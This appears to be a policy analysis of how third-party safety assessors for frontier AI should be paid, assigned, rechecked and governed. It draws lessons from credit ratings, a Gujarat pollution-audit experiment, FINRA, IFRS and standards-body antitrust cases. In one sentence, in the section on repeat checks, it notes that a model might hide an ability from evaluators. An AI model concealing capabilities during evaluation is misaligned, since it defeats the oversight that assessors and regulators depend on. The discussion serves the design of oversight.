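Suppose an assessor knows that a client deserves a worse result than the client wants. If it cares only about money, it will inflate the result when:

fee gained > chance of exposure × future income lost

The fee gained is the income the assessor would lose if the client went elsewhere. The table compares two assessors with the same total income, assuming that each has a 5% chance of exposure and that exposure would cost it half a year's income.

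| | 100 equal clients | 5 equal clients |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly income | $100 million | $100 million |
| Fee gained by keeping one client | $1 million | $20 million |
| Income lost if exposed | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss (5% of $50 million) | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Does inflating pay? | No | Yes |

A 2% chance of exposure is enough to keep an assessor with many clients honest, while an assessor with few clients needs a 40% chance. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so its assessors would be much more like the second. The incentive to inflate results disappears if every developer must use the same body, because refusing to inflate a result would not lose it any clients.

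Rating agencies also risked little by inflating grades. A bad mortgage bond might take years to fail, and regulated investors needed grades whether or not they trusted them. According to Clark and Hadfield, the SEC had shielded approved agencies from some lawsuits over inaccurate ratings, and courts accepted the argument that ratings were opinions protected by free speech. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) presents a mathematical model of competing agencies with these incentives. In the model, agencies inflate grades more when more investors take them at face value, or when the expected damage to the agencies' reputation is smaller. An earlier version of the paper concluded that agencies are therefore more likely to understate risk in a boom than in a recession.

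An AI assessor's mistakes might be even less likely to be discovered. If the assessor passed a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody tried to use it that way, the mistake might never come to light.

### Choosing the best of three

Published results can be too favourable even when every assessor is honest. Suppose each of three assessors has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that hires all three and publishes only the best result will get a pass with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With five assessors, the probability rises to about 41%.

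Banks did something similar with mortgage securities. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) showed that the practice can inflate published grades even when each agency's own estimate is unbiased. In a presentation of the work, Skreta and Veldkamp quoted Tom McGuire, a former Moody's executive, who said a bank that disagreed with Moody's could "tweak the numbers" or try a competitor such as S&P.

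Their model also explains why the bias might stay small for decades and then grow. Agencies reach similar answers about simple products, so an issuer gains little by asking several. They disagree more as products become more complex. Suppose three assessors score an AI model whose true safety score is 50. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will average 51.7. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it will average 58.5. Methods for testing frontier models are immature and assessors can disagree widely, so developers would gain a lot from shopping among assessors.

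More competition makes ratings shopping worse, because it gives the issuer more results to choose from. Bolton and colleagues found that when issuers can shop, two competing agencies can serve investors less well than a monopoly. They propose that the issuer pay before it learns the result, so the agency earns its fee either way, and that the agency be required to publish every rating it produces. Both requirements are needed, because an agency paid upfront may still want to please the client to win future work, and a disclosure rule doesn't cover a grade that the agency hints at informally before it signs a contract.

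With full disclosure, having several assessments would be a safeguard instead of a weakness. The table adds the assumption that each assessor wrongly fails 5% of safe models.

| Rule | Dangerous model passes | Safe model fails |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor decides | 10% | 5% |
| Developer publishes the best of three | 27% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three must pass it | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must pass it | 0.1% | 14% |

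The majority rule produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single assessor does, but costs three times as much. The improvement depends on the assessors making different mistakes, so they shouldn't all use the same benchmark.

Having investors pay for ratings again would remove the issuer's power to choose, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that it could cause the market for ratings to collapse. An investor who pays for a rating can't easily stop others from using it, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. An AI developer's customers would have the same problem.

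### What happened to the ratings

The most direct evidence on whether it matters who pays comes from S&P's switch to charging bond issuers in 1974. Moody's had charged issuers since 1970, while S&P still charged investors. In 2012 John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' grades for nearly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's for the same kinds of bond until S&P switched, and then the gap closed. The increase came in bonds that promised higher fees or were of lower credit quality, where an agency had the most to gain from a generous grade. The comparison shows that S&P gave higher grades once issuers paid, but it can't establish that those grades were less accurate, because S&P might previously have been too strict.

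In 2011, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied how competition affected credit ratings as Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious third competitor to Moody's and S&P. In industries where Fitch gained ground faster, Moody's and S&P gave higher grades, and those grades became worse at predicting both bond yields and defaults. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang later disputed the result. They argued that Fitch had grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways, and they found no ratings inflation after allowing for those differences.

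The kind of competitor also seems to matter. Han Xia found in 2014 that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to its credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began covering that company. A rival that sells to investors can expose a generous rating without risking the issuer's business.

Rating inflation was easiest to see in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that bundle many loans or bonds and divide the income into slices. The safest slice, which is paid first, usually carried an AAA grade. In a 2012 study of 916 CDOs, John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang found that a leading agency had often approved a larger AAA slice than its own model supported.

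The agency made the largest adjustments to its model's results where those results were least favorable to the issuer, and the CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Both findings suggest that the adjustments did not reflect useful information the model left out. Griffin and Tang also found that 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the agency's standard for AA. After accounting for both problems, they found that the average AAA slice had about as much protection as a BBB slice should have had.

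The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 it gave about 30 of these ratings every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year. Its revenue from structured products grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, when it made up 44% of the company's total revenue.

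### Reputation and the buyers' own mistakes

Clark and Hadfield overstate the commission's findings when they write that it pinned the blame "squarely" on the agencies. The commission called the agencies essential to the crash but also blamed weak regulation, reckless lending, excessive borrowing and poor management at large banks. Three dissenting members pointed out that investors had accepted the grades without checking them.

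The timing also makes it hard to blame issuer-pays alone. Issuers had been paying for more than thirty years before the crash, and Skreta and Veldkamp note that upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before it. In 2003 Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, economists at the Federal Reserve, used about 2,000 rating changes to test whether agencies delayed bad news to please issuers. They found little sign of it and concluded that concern for reputation was the stronger influence. But they studied ordinary bonds, which have thousands of issuers. A few investment banks arranged most mortgage securities, so an agency that lost one bank's business lost a great deal of work.

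Honest error also contributed. The agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, and so did many other people. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the safest-rated CDO slices and lost tens of billions of dollars. If they had known the ratings were worthless, they would presumably have sold more of the slices.

Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found in 2012 that during the boom of 2004 to 2006, buyers demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from large issuers than on similarly rated ones from small issuers. The large issuers' securities also lost more value afterwards. Buyers apparently suspected that large issuers got more generous ratings, but they didn't demand nearly enough extra yield to compensate.

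A damaged reputation can lead a rating agency to rate more generously. Clark and Hadfield cite research by Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker, who found that after errors forced S&P to withdraw some ratings, it won back business by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. An assessor that has lost the public's trust may likewise try to recover income by being more agreeable to the companies that pay it.

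Together, the studies indicate that payment by issuers raised grades, most strongly where products were complex and clients were large, but doesn't by itself explain the size of the crash.

### The Gujarat experiment

Studies of rating agencies have to infer what would have happened if the agencies had been paid differently. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment that tested a different payment system directly. The experiment, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, changed how auditors of industrial plants were chosen, paid and checked.

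Highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions on three visits. The auditors already faced several rules that people have since proposed for AI. They had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw certification for false reports. Even so, plants and auditors said a plant could buy a report for $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a price paid about $480 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

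The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, 240 plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. The other 233 plants had a different arrangement for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
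- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The researchers also secretly repeated readings at some of the plants that had kept the old system, to measure how honestly its auditors reported. Auditors there reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, while the repeat readings found only 19% in that range. A result slightly below the limit made a plant look legal without attracting attention.

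Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance across all pollutants fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more violations at the plants where they were assigned and paid independently, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors in the new system still reported 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

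Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants with the new arrangement. Water pollution clearly fell, but the reduction in air pollution was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, while the share of plants meeting the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The regulator did use those penalties, and about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity supply at least once in the year before the study. More honest audits would probably have done much less for the environment if the regulator had ignored them.

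The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them together. The best evidence on a single part is that the pollution levels auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group when pay for accuracy began in the second year. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment, since something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat visits helped. Auditors who had recently had an unexpected repeat visit at a plant under the old system became more accurate at such plants.

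Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. If a plant could still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to auditors even with occasional checks. With random assignment but no checks, the plant could still bribe its auditor. A central pool that paid too little would encourage auditors to skip the measurements. An AI standard-setting body that adopted only the cheapest of these measures probably wouldn't get the same result.

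### Remedies for rating agencies

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to stop issuers of structured securities from choosing which agency gave each new security its first rating. Under the proposal, by Al Franken and Roger Wicker, a board with a majority of investor representatives would have chosen the agency. Issuers could still have bought further ratings. The final Dodd-Frank Act told the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC reported in 2012, held a public discussion in 2013 and never created the board.

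Opponents feared that agencies with guaranteed work would stop trying to do it well, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as the government's own opinion. The first fear is reasonable, but the Gujarat design addresses it by rechecking auditors' work and paying them for accuracy. Nobody has tested the second. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

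The three large rating agencies briefly tried upfront payment. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got them to agree to charge for their preliminary work on mortgage securities, whether or not the issuer hired them for the final rating. The market for new mortgage securities had already collapsed, so the agreement produced little evidence about whether upfront payment works.

Rotation requires the assessed company to change assessors after a fixed period. Three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory rotation for company auditors during the hearings that led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress left it out. Widespread false reporting continued under Gujarat's three-year limit, which is a reason not to rely on rotation. A new auditor also has to win its next client, which is easier if it is lenient. Rotation is more useful when someone other than the assessed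 company picks the replacement.

Separating sales from analysis is meant to keep analysts from thinking about fees. Since 2015, the SEC has barred anyone with a role in sales from taking part in rating decisions. Earlier work by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues summarise, suggests that distance from the client helps. At one agency, the team that monitored CDOs after their sale judged them more accurately than the team that had rated them for business, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. But even analysts who never meet the sales team know who pays their employer, and the separation is hard to maintain. S&P paid a $20 million penalty in 2022 after its commercial staff pressed analysts over the rating of a mortgage security.

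Look-back reviews address a different source of bias, the hope of a job. Under Dodd-Frank, when an analyst leaves to work for a company whose rating he or she helped decide in the previous year, the agency must check whether the prospect of the job influenced the rating and correct it if so. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that departing analysts had inflated the ratings of their future employers but not of other companies. However, Elisabeth Kempf's 2020 study of analysts who moved to investment banks found that the more accurate analysts were more likely to get those jobs, and that analysts' accuracy improved when banks had more reason to hire. A total ban on such moves could therefore remove a reward for good work as well as a source of bias.

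Legal liability could increase the penalty for assessors whose failures are exposed, but assessors may refuse to work if the penalty becomes too high. In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act removed credit rating agencies' protection from certain investor lawsuits. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include ratings in the legal documents for new bonds, although the SEC required ratings there for some securities. With sales of those securities about to stop, the SEC suspended its requirement within days. If there were only a handful of AI assessors and the law required their approval before release, they could use the same tactic.

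### One assessor or several

Clark and Hadfield want private regulators of AI to compete under close government control. A government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every company would have to buy the services of one regulator but could switch to another. The regulators would choose their own methods and compete on cost and convenience. The government would measure results and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients missed the target. Both had ties to OpenAI when they proposed this, and Clark later co-founded Anthropic.

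The proposal depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. Accident rates would work reasonably well for cars, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, so companies would have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient regulator.

Clark and Hadfield also acknowledge that two or three developers couldn't support a competitive market of regulators. Their most promising precedent, the Medical Device Single Audit Program, is much larger. Manufacturers pay an approved auditor for one inspection that several countries accept, and the regulators attend some audits to check the auditors. By August 2018 the program had 14 auditing organisations for 2,711 manufacturers, or nearly 200 each, so an auditor could lose a client without losing much income.

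Their example of failure is American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration let manufacturers such as Boeing select and manage the employees who certified aircraft on the agency's behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, journalists reported that managers had discouraged staff from raising safety concerns. Government investigators had already found weak supervision. In the 2014 financial year, one inspector responsible for nearly 400 company employees doing this work reviewed only nine of them, or about 2%, compared with the 20% checks available to the regulator in Gujarat.

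*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version of regulatory markets. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by other people misusing their models. They would lose this protection if they acted recklessly or deceitfully. Ball argues that competition would keep the standards from becoming needlessly burdensome, and that specialised bodies could serve different kinds of developer.

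Ball expects developers to look for the most lenient certifier. Under his proposal, if the commission revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, all of its clients would lose their legal protection, even those that had done nothing wrong. This would give a careful developer reason to avoid a careless certifier. To limit conflicts of interest, Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off the certifiers' boards and capping the proportion of staff from industry. But his description of the system includes no rule about who pays the certifiers, and the evidence from credit ratings suggests this is a serious omission.

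ARI is more sceptical of private assessors. Its blueprint starts with the government doing all the examinations, because no healthy market of independent assessors exists. If one develops, each developer would be examined twice in every area of risk, at first once by the government and once by an accredited assessor chosen by the developer. Later, the government could replace its own examiners with a second private assessor, which it would assign, for most of the work. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and any marked disagreement between the two examinations would lead to a review.

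The second opinion would be valuable even if the developer chose a lenient assessor. Suppose the chosen assessor misses half of all dangerous models and the assigned one misses 10%. If either can stop a release, and their errors are independent, a dangerous model gets through only 5% of the time. ARI would also give assessors some protection from liability, but only while the government was examining the same risks itself. They would lose that protection as their findings became the main safeguard, so a careless assessor would then be more exposed to liability.

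*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) treats the issuer-pays model of credit ratings as the closest analogy to developers funding their own evaluators. It proposes that only money from outside the industry should pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while developers could fund shared testing equipment. The split is practical because writing definitions requires expert staff but little of the computing power that makes testing expensive.

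### What a handful of clients changes

Concentration also affects real ratings. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Duflo and colleagues report that the gap between the two sets of ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Frontier AI has so few developers that it would be an extreme case, and most of the remedies would need changes to work there.

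ARI wants to cap the share of an assessor's revenue that can come from any one developer, and says the cap should depend on the size of the market. If five developers paid equal fees, an assessor that worked for all of them would get 20% of its income from each, unless it also had clients in other industries. An assessor that worked for only two would get 50% from each. A 10% cap, which would be easy to meet in medical devices, would rule out every specialist assessor. Paying assessors from a common fund is more useful here, because a developer's share of the money matters much less when the developer can't withhold it.

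Random assignment would still stop a developer from dismissing an assessor. But if only three firms had the skills to examine a frontier model, each would have a 70% chance of being assigned the same developer at least once in three years. The firms would expect to work with every developer again, and developers would know which firms to keep on good terms with. Some assignments might also be unsuitable, for instance if only one of the three firms had enough biologists. The body could let a developer object to an assessor for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest, but not propose a replacement.

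Repeat checks would have to cover more of the work. If a body assessed 20 models a year and repeated 20% of the assessments, it would repeat only four, and an assessor that falsified one report a year would have about a one-in-three chance of escaping detection for five years. At the earlier estimate of $3 million in computing power per assessment, repeating all 20 would add about $60 million a year, though repeating only the most important tests would cost less. The checks would also provide weaker evidence than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same smoke, because a model might hide the same ability from both teams.

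Paying assessors for accuracy would be difficult to do fairly. Gujarat's regulator had dozens of audit firms to rank, with many readings from each. Suppose two AI assessors examined the same 20 models and disagreed about four, with the same assessor more lenient each time. If both were equally strict, chance would make that particular assessor the more lenient one in all four cases about 6% of the time. This would justify a closer look at the lenient assessor but would be weak evidence for cutting its fee. Testing assessors on planted weaknesses, as an accreditation test might, would provide more data without waiting for more models.

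Ball's collective penalty might be too severe to use. If five developers shared two certifiers, revoking one certifier's licence could remove legal protection from three of the five. A government that feared the effect on the industry might hesitate, and the certifier would know it. Clark and Hadfield draw the same lesson from credit ratings, where so many rules and contracts relied on the approved agencies that the threat to withdraw approval lost its force. The threat of a smaller penalty, such as a fine on the certifier and an immediate re-examination of its clients, would be more believable.

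If every developer had to use a single body, developers couldn't shop for a lenient assessor, and the assessor wouldn't fear losing clients. SAFA would not have these advantages if membership were voluntary, because a developer could leave after a bad result. A monopoly also has no rival to expose its mistakes, so outsiders it didn't pay, most obviously government examiners or publicly funded laboratories, would still need to repeat its checks.

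The prospect of a job with a developer would be the hardest conflict of interest to control. An analyst who leaves a rating agency can work for thousands of companies, whereas many specialists in frontier AI have only a few likely employers, most of them developers they would have assessed. A two-year ban on moving to a developer could discourage good people from becoming assessors. Look-back reviews, in which a second team re-examines any assessments of the new employer that a departing assessor worked on in the past year, would be cheaper and deter fewer recruits. They would be feasible because the body would carry out so few assessments.

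## Who governs the body, and how rivals can misuse it

Rules about fees and future jobs can help keep an assessor honest, but the board decides what the assessor tests for and what happens to a developer that fails. Developers that control the board can weaken a standard for everyone, or write one that only a rival will fail.

### FINRA's public majority

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, three from large firms and one from a mid-size firm. The other three come from particular lines of business, such as trading on an exchange floor. A few giant firms therefore can't take every industry seat. If all the governors vote, the industry governors need the votes of at least two public governors to pass a rule.

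The weak point is the definition of "public". Thomas explains that a public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage, while an industry governor must have a current or recent association with one. FINRA's by-laws count only the past year as recent, so an executive who left a brokerage 13 months ago can take a public seat. The test also leaves out ties to many other financial companies, including fund managers that trade through brokers. In 2017 the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association, whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, complained that many public governors had ties to the financial industry. If two of the 12 public governors consistently side with the industry, the industry wins by 12 votes to 10.

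### Separating the people who write standards from the people who pay

The IFRS Foundation's accounting standards come from a body that began much as SAFA would. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London. It was "a club" for its first quarter-century, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's members, most of them full-time, gave up ties to their old firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control.

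The foundation now has three layers. Trustees raise the money and appoint the technical board, but they can't take part in its decisions about standards. Since 2009, a monitoring board of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, has approved the appointment of trustees. Under the foundation's constitution, these authorities approve only the trustees, so they have less control over the technical board than Gadinis suggests when he describes their power as a veto over who sits on it.

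A company that dislikes a draft standard can't vote on it or remove its authors. This separation protects less well against governments that can refuse to use the standards. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European politicians wanted to let banks stop reporting some assets at their collapsing market prices. The European Commission threatened to change the rule for Europe on its own. The technical board gave way within days and skipped its usual public consultation.

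The monitoring board was created a few months later, but its members can also apply pressure. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, accused the foundation's newer sustainability board of pursuing "political and social agendas", as Treasury Today reported, and told the trustees not to let it divert them from funding the accounting board. In the same speech, he suggested that if it did, the SEC might reconsider accepting foreign companies' accounts prepared under the foundation's accounting standards.

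Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants a similar board for AI. He points out that developers already have safety frameworks and internal review committees. Microsoft's review process for sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. He argues that the companies lack a common written standard and independent auditors to check that they followed it. He would keep the board private because the president can now dismiss the heads of almost any federal agency.

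His accounting example supports the design but also shows how hard it is to achieve. Reform took 28 years and depended on the SEC, whose approval the club badly wanted. SAFA has no equivalent of the SEC yet. State governments, insurers or large customers could fill that role by refusing to rely on SAFA's certificates until its founders gave up control of the standards.

### When the voters have money at stake

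A credit default swap works like insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. People can disagree about whether a default has happened, so since 2009 regional Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees have decided for the whole market. A full committee has 15 voting firms: ten banks that deal in swaps and five investors. A firm can vote even if it has bought or sold swaps on the borrower.

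A ruling on a default needs 80% of the committee's votes, or 12 out of 15. If the vote falls short, three outside experts review the question. All three must agree to overturn a view that at least 60% of the members supported, but two are enough if support was lower. The ten banks therefore can't decide a question alone, and any four firms can send it to the experts.

These rules don't help when 12 members share an interest. The committees publish each firm's vote but not its holdings, so outsiders can't check whether a firm voted to protect its own money. On 1 March 2012 the European committee ruled unanimously that Greece had not yet defaulted, although a deal that would impose huge losses on bondholders was under way. It unanimously ruled the other way eight days later, after Greece forced reluctant bondholders into the deal. Both rulings had a basis in the contracts, but many critics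 distrusted the first because banks that might have to pay out had voted on it.

In 2024 the law firm Linklaters reviewed the committees for ISDA, the derivatives trade association. It recommended, among other changes, adding independent members and publishing more of the reasoning behind decisions. ISDA also proposed giving a separate governance committee the power to change the rules, a power the voting firms had held until then.

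An AI body could copy the automatic referral to outside experts, but it shouldn't let developers vote on individual cases. Developers would nearly always share an interest in a narrow definition of a reportable accident, and each would gain if the body delayed a competitor's model. By contrast, a bank's interests vary from case to case, because it may have sold swaps on one borrower and bought them on the next.

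### Boilers, plastic pipes and swap exchanges

Courts have seen companies use technical standards against their rivals. In 1971 a small company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. Hydrolevel's device had a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code, which most states had written into law. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether the code allowed such a delay.

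ASME passed the letter to the chairman, who had helped write the question he was now answering. His reply implied that devices with a delay were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*. ASME hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it, but it had let the two men speak in its name.

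A standards body needs rules for how it interprets its standards as well as for how it writes them. If a developer asks whether a model that keeps long-term memories can pass a safety test, the body should find out which company's product the question is really about and let that company respond before answering. Staff with no stake in the matter should write the reply, and the body should publish it and allow appeals.

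*Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, decided in 1988, concerned a vote on the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code, which many American governments adopt. One of the association's expert panels had backed a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in more buildings, and members would vote on it at their annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipes, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. The companies spent more than $100,000 on this effort and directed their recruits at the meeting with walkie-talkies. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

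The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, and they said they were worried about toxic fumes from burning plastic. The Supreme Court still refused to treat the campaign as protected lobbying of government. An AI body should assume that rivals will look for gaps in its rules. It could give each company and its affiliates one shared vote, require members to join well before a ballot, and stop a general meeting from overturning an expert finding without technical reasons.

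The third case concerned licences that competitors needed. In 2015, 12 large banks, ISDA and the data company Markit agreed to pay about $1.87 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors in credit default swaps. The investors alleged that the banks had blocked plans for exchange trading of swaps, which would have reduced the banks' profits as middlemen. The exchanges needed licences from ISDA and Markit, and the banks allegedly used their influence over both to have the licences refused. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't prove the allegations. In a related European case, ISDA and Markit promised in 2016 to license on fair terms and to limit the banks' influence over licensing decisions.

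SAFA could gain similar power if it owned the benchmarks or certificates that customers expected. Its staff, not its members, should decide who can use them, on published terms that are the same for founders and outsiders. It should also set a deadline for each assessment, because otherwise it could damage a rival by delaying the assessment of that rival's model.

### Thomas's board and its deadlock

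Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. Member developers would jointly elect the industry governors, so no company would have a seat by right. He accepts, though, that each founder may need its own seat at first. Terms would last more than four years and end at different times. Only the board could remove a governor, which would protect governors from a change of government.

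Elections alone might not stop a few companies from dominating. If seven developers filled each seat by simple majority, four allied companies could win every seat. FINRA reserves seats for smaller firms, an approach that would suit an AI body too. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis also wanted representatives of the open-source community on the board. Under Thomas's design, foreign developers and companies that deploy open-weight models would have rules to follow but no part in governing the SRO.

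A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for independent governor, who would each need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto an appointment. For the first board, Congress would either name the independent governors in the law or set up a selection committee that included government and civil society. Thomas thinks this process would produce governors whom the industry respects and whose temperament is closer to an activist investor's than an eminent scientist's.

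This double approval could let industry governors end the independent majority by blocking replacements. Suppose the board has eight independent governors and six from industry. Three industry governors are enough to deny a candidate a majority of the six. If terms last five years, about 1.6 independent seats fall vacant each year, so the three could end the independent majority in about 15 months. The simplest remedy is to keep departing governors in office until a successor wins approval. Alternatively, the nominating committee could fill the seat without the industry's consent after 90 days.

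Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubt that a formal majority is enough. They warn of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board loses sight of the public's priorities. On the 14-member board, if two independent governors switched sides, an 8–6 majority would become an 8–6 defeat. Double approval could even speed up the drift, because a candidate who had strongly criticised developers would struggle to get four industry votes.

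One proposal would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. If those groups chose their own representatives, developers couldn't filter them out. The case for including allies is stronger now that 21 countries and the EU have called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan reported in September. Foreign governors generally couldn't see classified test results, but they could still vote on general rules while governors with clearance handled secret cases.

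Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would supplement board seats with separate public-interest institutions that evaluate the models. Developers would have to commit, in a single agreement, to several years of funding and to giving access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would go further and create several specialised private bodies, each under a different federal agency. One might assess cyber risk and another biological risk, and only the government could keep a company out of the market. A company would gain less by capturing any one body, but each body would probably be smaller and poorer than the companies it assessed.

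### Shares, secondments and future jobs

Developers that look like rivals may also own parts of each other. Court filings in early 2025 showed that Google held about 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights, and Anthropic rents large amounts of computing power from Google. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. Later share sales will have changed these percentages. If SAFA's rules counted two companies as one voter when one owned more than 10% of the other, the three founders might have only two votes between them.

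Recusal would solve only part of the problem. A governor from Google might step aside when the board considered an Anthropic model, but Google would also gain from a delay to an OpenAI model. With so few competitors, industry governors would have a conflict of interest in almost every case. Thomas would let developers appeal enforcement decisions to the full board. A panel of independent governors should hear those appeals instead, leaving industry governors to vote on general rules.

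Staff who own shares have the same conflict. An assessor with $2 million of Anthropic stock would gain $200,000 if good news raised the price by 10%, and might also gain from bad news about a competitor. A total ban on owning shares in developers would be clearer than recusal. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*, which also makes a ban easier to impose because former employees can sell listed shares much more easily than private ones. The ban should cover large cloud providers and chipmakers but allow broad index funds, since otherwise staff would have trouble saving for retirement.

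SAFA's reported shortlist shows how few experts have no ties. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser according to 李, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and also advises CAISI. Beth Barnes, another possible adviser, runs METR, which might test models against SAFA's standards. These ties don't mean either would give bad advice, but a body that called either of them independent would need a looser definition than FINRA's. It should also publish the advisers' ties and keep them from taking part in related decisions.

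Thomas would bring in current expertise through secondments, in which engineers work for the body temporarily and then return to their employers. These engineers can help draft tests, but they could take the secret questions back to their employers, and an engineer hoping for promotion may hesitate to propose a rule that would hurt the company. Secondees should therefore work only on published tests and shouldn't assess any developer's model. The body should pay them during the secondment so that their employers have no say over their bonuses.

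He also wants each developer to appoint safety officers, who would form a committee across companies and could warn the board directly. The body might license the officers who sign off on evaluations. Officers would then risk their own licences by approving a dangerous model, and could still use them in another job if they resigned in protest. Licensing would help only if the body protected officers who refused to sign and punished those who signed carelessly.

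Governors can accept longer cooling-off periods than assessors can, because a good governor doesn't need to be an AI engineer and has more places to work afterwards. A two-year ban on joining a developer would be reasonable. People leaving a developer should also have to wait before becoming governors. At the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors, an accountant can become chair only after at least five years out of practice. That is longer than FINRA's one-year wait, but it applies only to the chair.

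Government appointment doesn't remove the problem either. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman named new PCAOB board members who included former executives of companies they would oversee, according to *Donald Trump Is Kneecapping Corporate Oversight* (2026) in Jacobin, a socialist magazine hostile to the administration. But experience in an audit firm can help someone find its mistakes, and American law reserves two of the PCAOB's five seats for accountants. A fixed waiting period for every member would at least ensure that such ties weren't recent.

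### Would the body keep competitors out?

The three companies planning SAFA would write rules that might later bind competitors who had no say in them. 李 reports that some in the industry fear a new barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. Meta would probably be outside the first round of assessments. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and says each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

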